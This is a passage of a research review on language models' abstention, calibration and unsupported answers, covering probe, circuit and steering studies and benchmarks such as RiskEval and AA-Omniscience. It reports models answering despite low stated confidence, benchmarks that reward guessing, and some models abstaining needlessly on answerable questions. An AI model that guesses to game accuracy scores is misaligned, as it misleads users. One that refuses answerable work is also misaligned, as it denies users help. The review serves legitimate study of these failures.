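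The researchers tested the components' roles more directly by removing them. Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, so on balance these components do favor abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, although it should have had the opposite effect. It switched 31.7% of decisions to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing equally many components at random. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer.

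The study explains unsupported answers mainly by the order of events inside the model. Through the first 80% of the layers, the contributions push toward answering even when the model ends up correctly abstaining. After that, the margin in favor of answering drops sharply in the correct abstentions. In the unsupported answers, it keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then falls, but not below zero. The researchers conclude that models build up a commitment to answering early and correct it late and too weakly.

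To test whether the correction is too weak, they multiplied the components' outputs.

| | Unsupported answers (share of unanswerable questions) | Needless abstentions (share of answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At this strength the two effects are almost equal and opposite, so the correcting components do not look weak. The effects differed only at extreme strengths. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 eliminated nearly all needless abstentions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting components by the same amount left unsupported answers at about 26%.

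The researchers read this as evidence that the abstention signal is too weak to cause abstention by itself. But multiplying an output by 1,000 makes it overwhelm the rest of the internal state, and the margin compares the highest-scoring of 17 abstaining tokens with the highest-scoring token in the remaining vocabulary. When the state is scrambled, the top token will usually come from the much larger set, which counts as answering. This could produce the asymmetry even if the correcting components are not weak. It could also help explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more.

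### A classifier that reads the circuit

Adding up the contributions discards information about which circuit components they came from, so the researchers trained a small neural network on the separate contributions to predict whether a question has an answer. Its prediction determines whether the model should answer or abstain, and the model itself stays unchanged.

This raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. The same kind of network reached only about 69% when it used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, so the choice of components matters. On two datasets not used in its training, the classifier beat the margin by 6.9 points on average.

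Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Unsupported answers fell much less, from 29.6% to about 24.5% of unanswerable questions, as calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures. The results differed widely between datasets.

| Why the question has no answer | Unsupported answers, before → after | Needless abstentions, before → after |
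|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| The passage does not contain it | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| A document is missing | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

The classifier prevented most unsupported answers to open questions, but hardly any when the passage lacked the answer. When a document was missing, it more than doubled unsupported answers. Its cut-off could be stricter, but that would bring back some of the needless abstentions.

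### The triage study

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical triage, where the stakes are higher. They asked the models whether each of 400 cases contained a clinical hazard. A physician wrote half the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance program.

Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A probe trained on the same model's internal state separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and reported a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

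That subtraction has no clear meaning because sensitivity is the share of hazards that a method flags at one cut-off, while AUROC depends only on how it ranks the cases. A method that scored every hazard 0.4 and every benign case 0.3 would have an AUROC of 1, but it would flag no hazards at a cut-off of 0.5.

Qwen's answers can be compared with the probe by AUROC, which for a yes-or-no method equals the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases correctly left unflagged). Qwen's answers had a sensitivity of 45.1% and a specificity of 84.4%, so their AUROC is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.648, which is 33 points below the probe's. The probe's accuracy was 96%, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers.

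The scoring also widened the gap. A hazard counted as detected only if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Replies often addressed the care coordinator instead, with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the list missed. A refined list raised the model's sensitivity from 45% to 73%. In addition, 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions, which a model could recognise without recommending urgent care.

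A more serious problem is that hazardous and benign cases came mostly from different sources.

| | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |
| Total | 144 | 256 |

Suppose that a probe could tell only whether a physician had written the case, and called every such case hazardous. It would be right about 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 benign cases. Its AUROC would be

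(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

without any information about medical danger. That is well above the 0.648 of the model's own answers.

However, the source of the cases cannot explain the whole result. If every hazardous case is paired with every benign case, physicians wrote both cases in only 24% of the pairs. Even if all of the probe's ranking errors fell among these pairs, its AUROC within them would still be about 0.92, given its overall AUROC of 0.982. The probe must therefore have detected some other difference between hazardous and benign cases.

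That difference may be vocabulary. Like the arithmetic probes of Goel and colleagues, this probe already did well at layer 0 (AUROC 0.964), where little information besides the wording is available. Messages about overdoses or allergic reactions use different words from routine ones, so the probe could have learned which words go with danger even if the model never represented the cases as dangerous.

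### Correcting answers by changing the internal state

If the right information is present but fails to reach the output, strengthening it should correct the answer. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the internal state while the model writes:

new state = old state + strength × direction

Basu and colleagues tried steering and three related methods. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can change. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into thousands of features. The table gives the best result for each method.

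| Change to the internal state | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Raising hazard-related features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

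The Steerling result looks like random disturbance. Switching off hazard-related concepts corrected some of the model's misses when it should have caused more, and switching off random concepts corrected even more (26 of 85). Raising random features in Qwen had as little effect as raising hazard-related ones, so those edits may have been too weak to test anything.

Steering worked best at layer 23. The steering direction ran from the average internal state for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. At a strength of 1, it corrected five misses and spoiled five detections, while a random direction corrected seven and spoiled seven. At a strength of 5, the chosen direction had a net gain of ten cases and the random one a net loss of six, so steering at that strength did more than disturb the model. A strength of 10 produced the best result, but the researchers had no random-direction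 test at that strength for comparison.

They also built the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and gave no results for benign cases. Without those results, we can't tell whether the model's judgment improved or it just gave more warnings, because a model that sent every patient to the emergency room would also correct every missed hazard without losing any correct detections.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, describes controls that steering experiments need: steering in random directions at the same strength, rewording the statements without changing the facts, and measuring the effect on other abilities. In one experiment that Huang reviews, steering selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. It also made the model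 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, which a truthfulness score alone would not show.

Steering may fail because a probe relies on features that the model's answer does not depend on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B, instructed to respond incorrectly to factual statements. They broke its internal state into features and ranked these by how closely they matched a truth probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

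Removing the features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Even the features on both lists did not control honesty. In one test, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and did not improve accuracy.

A model can be able to answer a medical exam question correctly even when steering does not make it do so. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes got wrong but answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. None of the 29 steering set-ups tested on Llama improved accuracy, nor did any of the nine tested on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, but taking the majority answer from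 ten attempts raised it by 7.4 points.

The signal Liu tried to use for steering was weak. The probe classified 71.6% of the wrong answers correctly, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. The failure to steer with it is therefore little evidence about whether steering would work with a clearer signal. A separate probe for correctness predicted wrong answers modestly better than chance (AUROC 0.61), so reading an internal state can help decide when to abstain even if changing that state does not help.

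The experiment closest to known-false content used math problems with contradictory or missing information. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. One problem asked how many license plates have two different letters, then required the two letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The first probe classified the problem as unsolvable, but the second predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

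That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first probe had an AUROC of only 0.655 in Llama. Its AUROC in the other six models ranged from 0.728 to 0.872. Xiros and colleagues also found that telling models a problem might be unsolvable changed the second probe's readings more often than the first's. In Gemma 4 31B, the reading changed only on the second probe for 34.6% of problems and only on the first for 6.6%. The hint therefore seems to affect whether the model says a problem is unsolvable more than whether its internal state marks the problem as unsolvable.

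Steering Qwen3-4B toward abstention at every token raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1% to as much as 60–80%. The researchers then steered only at tokens where the first probe estimated a more than 50% chance that the problem was unsolvable. This increased abstention on unsolvable problems while keeping it low on solvable ones, and it also worked in Qwen3-30B. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same method shifted the probes' readings but did not change how often the models abstained. The first probe was slightly better in Gemma than in Qwen3-4B (0.814 against 0.790), so a weak probe cannot explain the failure in Gemma.

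Changing internal signals has similarly inconsistent effects on other decisions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that steering could reverse a model's decision on whether to call a tool. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents moving through a simple grid. Changing an internal state that clearly reflected the agent's decisiveness did not reliably change its actions, but inserting a suggested action into its written reasoning did. How easily researchers can read a signal is therefore a poor guide to whether changing it will affect behaviour.

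### Control or knowledge?

Unanswerable questions have lower margins on average, but this doesn't show that a model registered any particular question as unanswerable. The ones it answers may be those for which its internal state carries the weakest signs of a problem. Those errors would then be failures of knowledge after all.

The circuit classifier is a better test because it works from contributions already present in the model. It prevented most of the unsupported answers on open questions, which is evidence of a failure of control. But it prevented almost none on questions about passages, so the models may not have noticed that the answer was missing. The result for open questions could also be due to wording, since unsolved research problems are worded differently from factual questions and a classifier trained on labeled examples could learn that difference.

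Some of the failures are also debatable. One passage stated that many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures had not returned to parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This counts as an unsupported answer in the dataset, although the model had in effect corrected the false premise. The answer to the multiple sclerosis question is reasonable too, if unproven.

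The triage study is weaker evidence of a failure of control, because its probe may have relied on wording that played no part in the model's judgment. If so, the corrections would be expected to fail. Liu's exam questions are better evidence that a model can fail to use what it has learned, since the model usually answered them correctly. The selective steering of the Qwen3 models adds some evidence that a readable sign of a contradiction can be turned into a refusal.

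Both main studies used small open models. The triage models had about 7 and 8 billion weights, and most of the circuit experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion. The circuit study also tested its classifier on models with 27 and 35 billion weights, where it improved decisions by 6.3 points on new datasets, close to the average for all the models. Neither study tested the much larger models that most people use.

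## Whether models abstain when their own confidence says they should

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much a wrong answer costs.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns on average

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

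This is zero or more, and so no worse than abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. For λ = 10 it is 10/11, or 0.909. A model that is 70% confident should abstain, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points on average.

| Penalty λ | Abstention threshold | Value of answering at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
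| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −29.3 |

Known-false content is at the bottom of this scale. A model that assigns its own answer a 5% chance of being right should withhold it whenever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe an equivalent scoring rule that gives partial credit t for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A credit of 75% sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

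Most popular benchmarks neither penalize wrong answers nor give credit for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage guessing by selecting models on such scores, and propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

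A model can still lose points under a stated rule, either by ignoring the threshold or by applying it to a confidence that is too high.

### Answering whatever the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test they call RiskEval on ten models, with penalties of up to 100. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions written by experts).

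Each prompt stated the scoring rule, including the score of zero for replying "ABSTAIN", and asked the model for its best answer and its confidence as a number. The prompt did not give the threshold, so the model had to work it out.

As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. In a second version, the prompt told them to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference.

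Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, replacing a model's answer with an abstention if its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table gives results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. To make scores comparable across penalties, the researchers divided each score by 1 + λ, so at λ = 10 a right answer scores 0.09 and a wrong one scores −0.91.

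| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from its own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
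| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. When the average also included the small penalties, only Gemini 3 Flash scored above zero, at 0.005.

The rule did no better because the models were badly calibrated on HLE. GPT-4.1-mini's average confidence was 91% and its calibration error 0.84, which implies that it was right only about 7% of the time. A threshold of 0.909 can't catch a wrong answer that a model gives with 95% confidence. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because it stated the lowest confidence, so the rule suppressed nearly all its answers.

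Poor calibration can also make a model's decisions look consistent. At high penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched the rule on 62% of the questions, the highest rate of any model. But it also had the worst score under the rule, because it often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

The HLE results therefore give little support to the idea that models recognise their errors and answer anyway. The GPQA results are better evidence for it. Nine of the ten models had calibration errors between 0.06 and 0.26 on GPQA, and the rule raised their scores by 0.02 to 0.11, averaged over all penalties, leaving all nine well above zero. The gains were small, but the models' stated confidence on these questions contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

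### The wording matters more than the stakes

Both RiskEval prompts asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) examined the effect of wording. The main experiment used 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from three training stages of four model families. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions and stated the rule Kalai and colleagues had proposed, including the threshold. In half the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

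| Share of questions on which models abstained | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. An abstention rate of 93% with the line left little room for an increase, but four other models abstained on only 38–66% of the questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

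Some of the decisions are inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. Without the added line, one version of OLMo 3 declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions, though the average across the 12 versions was 13.5%.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right. Given a probability of 0.7, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer. So the small models had trouble applying a threshold even when they did not have to estimate their confidence.

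Larger models had this ability but did not use it in practice. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but when it judged its own answers, the higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points.

Wang and colleagues and Moon both found that the size of the stakes barely affected how often models abstained, but the models made opposite errors. RiskEval's models answered nearly everything, while Moon's, with the added line, declined nearly everything, even at a threshold of 0.5, where answering more would have earned points. Judged only by their abstention rate at a high threshold, Moon's models would have appeared to follow it.

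An outside threshold again helped, but not in every test. Moon separately asked each model whether its answer was true, then used labeled questions to calibrate the probability it gave to "true". With a threshold of 0.5 on the calibrated probability, 46% of the answers passed, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves whether to answer, with the added line, they answered only 7% of the questions. But when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, a threshold of 0.75 scored worse than abstaining on every question.

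Larger models respond more to the stakes. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated thresholds. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always abstains. Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximize their score. They chose better when they handled answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score as separate steps, so part of the failure may come from having to do all three at once.

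### Evidence that confidence guides abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's confidence predicts when it abstains, so it does not ignore its confidence altogether. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They measured confidence from the probability of the chosen option, using a rescaling fitted on other questions to make confidence match accuracy. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

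GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. Near that level, a 10-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstention by about 12 points.

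The researchers also gave the models explicit thresholds between 0 and 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%.

This study differed from RiskEval in ways that could explain the stronger response. It stated the threshold instead of a penalty, and the models only had to output a number from 1 to 5. The researchers also chose conditions under which models did abstain. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first offered the option. The threshold prompt hardly worked on Gemma, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. These choices suit a study of how abstention works, but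 they make the results a poor guide to how often models abstain.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's internal state toward high or low confidence. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. However, the researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining. The direction therefore included information about abstaining, which could have produced some of the effect on its own.

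The steering also shows that Gemma's confidence only weakly predicts its accuracy. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model had been withholding mainly wrong answers, forcing it to give them would have lowered its accuracy much more.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined what stated confidence measures. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that a second stage would follow. In the second stage, the model saw its answer and chose either to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

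Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a model's stated confidence predicted its second decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC for the decision was on average 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The gap was similar for the four of the eight models that reason before answering. Confidence calculated from the models' output probabilities showed no such gap.

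A simple rule could produce the gap, such as abstaining whenever confidence is below 60%. The model's confidence would then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicts which answers are right.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason first, what remained still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

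This test does not rule out the less surprising possibility that stated confidence is a flawed estimate of correctness and that the later decision relies on the same estimate. The flaws would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

On either explanation, the internal state seems to determine much of the decision early. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after it had answered, before it saw the instructions for the second stage. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Before the model had answered, the AUROC for predicting the decision was only 0.68. Steering the model toward low stated confidence also increased abstention, even after Kumaran removed the part of the steering direction shared with the output probabilities.

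These results weaken the idea that models know their confidence but ignore it. In Kumaran's experiment, the models mostly acted in line with their stated confidence, but that confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. All eight models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the model and questions.

That experiment kept the stakes fixed, so it does not contradict RiskEval. A model that always abstains below 50% confidence uses its confidence consistently, but it will abstain equally often whether the penalty λ is 1 or 100. Much of the evidence fits a confidence cutoff that can shift with the wording but hardly changes with the penalty. GPT-5-nano's cutoff in RiskEval would have to be very low, since the model answered almost everything with an average confidence of only 51%.

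This also limits how well an outside rule can use stated confidence. If stated confidence mainly reflects how readily the model commits to an answer, a threshold on it will miss many of the wrong answers that the model readily commits to. Training models to state better-calibrated confidence addresses the cause of this problem.

### Bets, searches and objections from users

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with actions in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for probabilities on forecasting questions from the site Metaculus, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own probability favored. Several, including the GPT models, placed most of their bets on the opposite side.

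These bets may be less irrational than they seem. Market odds are evidence, so a model may have good reason to change its mind after seeing them. A model may also bet on the outcome it thinks is more likely rather than the underpriced one. If it gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the profitable bet is against the event. In a practice round with a fair coin, six of the seven models always made the profitable bet. But both outcomes of a fair coin are equally likely, so the practice round could not reveal this mistake.

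Another of their experiments is closer to acting on known-false content. Models could either answer a trivia question directly or call a search tool. The prompt described the tool's answers as reliably correct and instructed models to search only if they were unsure. Most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was practically absent for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's output probabilities. Models often answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero. Neither the market's information nor a penalty calculation can explain that.

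In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model would first give up the answers it was less confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to doing this, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Both figures are imprecise because only seven models were tested.

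### Turning down tasks

An agent can also abstain by declining a task before starting it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to solve programming problems. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, so a model should accept a contract only if it thought its chance of success was above 50%. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and learned the result of every one it accepted. The researchers selected problems so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

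All the models overestimated their chances of success, and many of the larger ones at first accepted too many contracts. Some then learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made about zero profit.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, and the estimates were the problem. This seems to contradict Pal and colleagues, but the two teams asked for confidence differently. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision on the same contract, so a model could adjust one to match the other, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for them in separate conversations.

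The test of rationality was also lenient, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices and then checked whether those choices fitted that attitude. Sonnet 3.5 began declining half the contracts while its predicted success rate stayed well above 50%. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion. It could also mean that past failures changed the model's decisions more than its stated estimates, in which case its decisions were the better sign of what it had learned.

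Models did not reliably get better at predicting their own success as they got further into a task. The researchers asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call on 500 real software problems that required many steps. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better at the end than at the start. The models that reasoned at length were no better at predicting success than the others.

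### Newer models and questions without a right answer

The main earlier baseline is *AbstentionBench* (2025), in which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues used twenty datasets to test whether models abstain on unanswerable questions. They found that fine-tuning a model for reasoning can make it worse at abstaining.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited an earlier case, and asked which of five legal holdings the court had cited it for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied.

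The six text-generating models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the much older GPT-4o-mini did worst. All six abstained on fewer than 8% of the questions that did have a right answer. Where a model had reasoning settings, Demir used the lowest one above none, so more reasoning might have changed the results.

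Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding on 30% of the questions that had no right one, but it abstained needlessly on 26% of the others. It made about 130 fewer wrong choices on the first group than Gemini did, and at least 660 more needless abstentions on the second. On these figures alone, Jev's caution is worthwhile only if a wrong citation is at least five times as bad as an unnecessary check.

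The most recent results for the largest models come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a later ranking by the company, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

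Much of that progress comes from higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and left only about 9% unanswered or partly answered. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's latest results, at 79%.

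Some of Google's Gemini 4 models, by contrast, have a hallucination rate of only 4%, meaning that they give wrong answers to 4% of the questions they don't answer correctly. Frontier models can therefore withhold most of their wrong answers. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%. The benchmark also uses a single fixed penalty, so it can't show whether any of these models would abstain more if errors were penalized more heavily.

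## Training models to abstain and adding outside rules that do it for them

Kalai and colleagues first argued that accuracy benchmarks encourage guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If only right answers score a point, and an answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of abstaining = 0

so guessing pays whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about three points and writes about 997 falsehoods. The same scoring rewards a model for giving an answer that it registers as 95% likely to be false.

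The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 also explains where the guesses come from. Under simplified conditions, if a given share of facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least roughly that share of facts wrong. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, and later training has to remove these errors.

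To show how accuracy scores discourage abstaining, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| | Accuracy, without → with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
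| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy score but raised its score when the scoring deducted a point for each error. Scores also rose when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models (from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini), so the gain comes mainly from the penalty and not from announcing it. The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy discourages a useful fix, but not how many such fixes developers have rejected.

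### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also penalize errors during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy benchmarks do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

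reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only if the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so honest confidence gets the highest average score. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and stating 0.9 scores 0.27. An honest model's average score is p², which increases with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises its score.

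Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after deleting one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained with the usual reward. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other question sets, their calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46.

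The method improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On the training task, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the output probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward. A threshold on the new confidence would therefore still let many wrong answers through.

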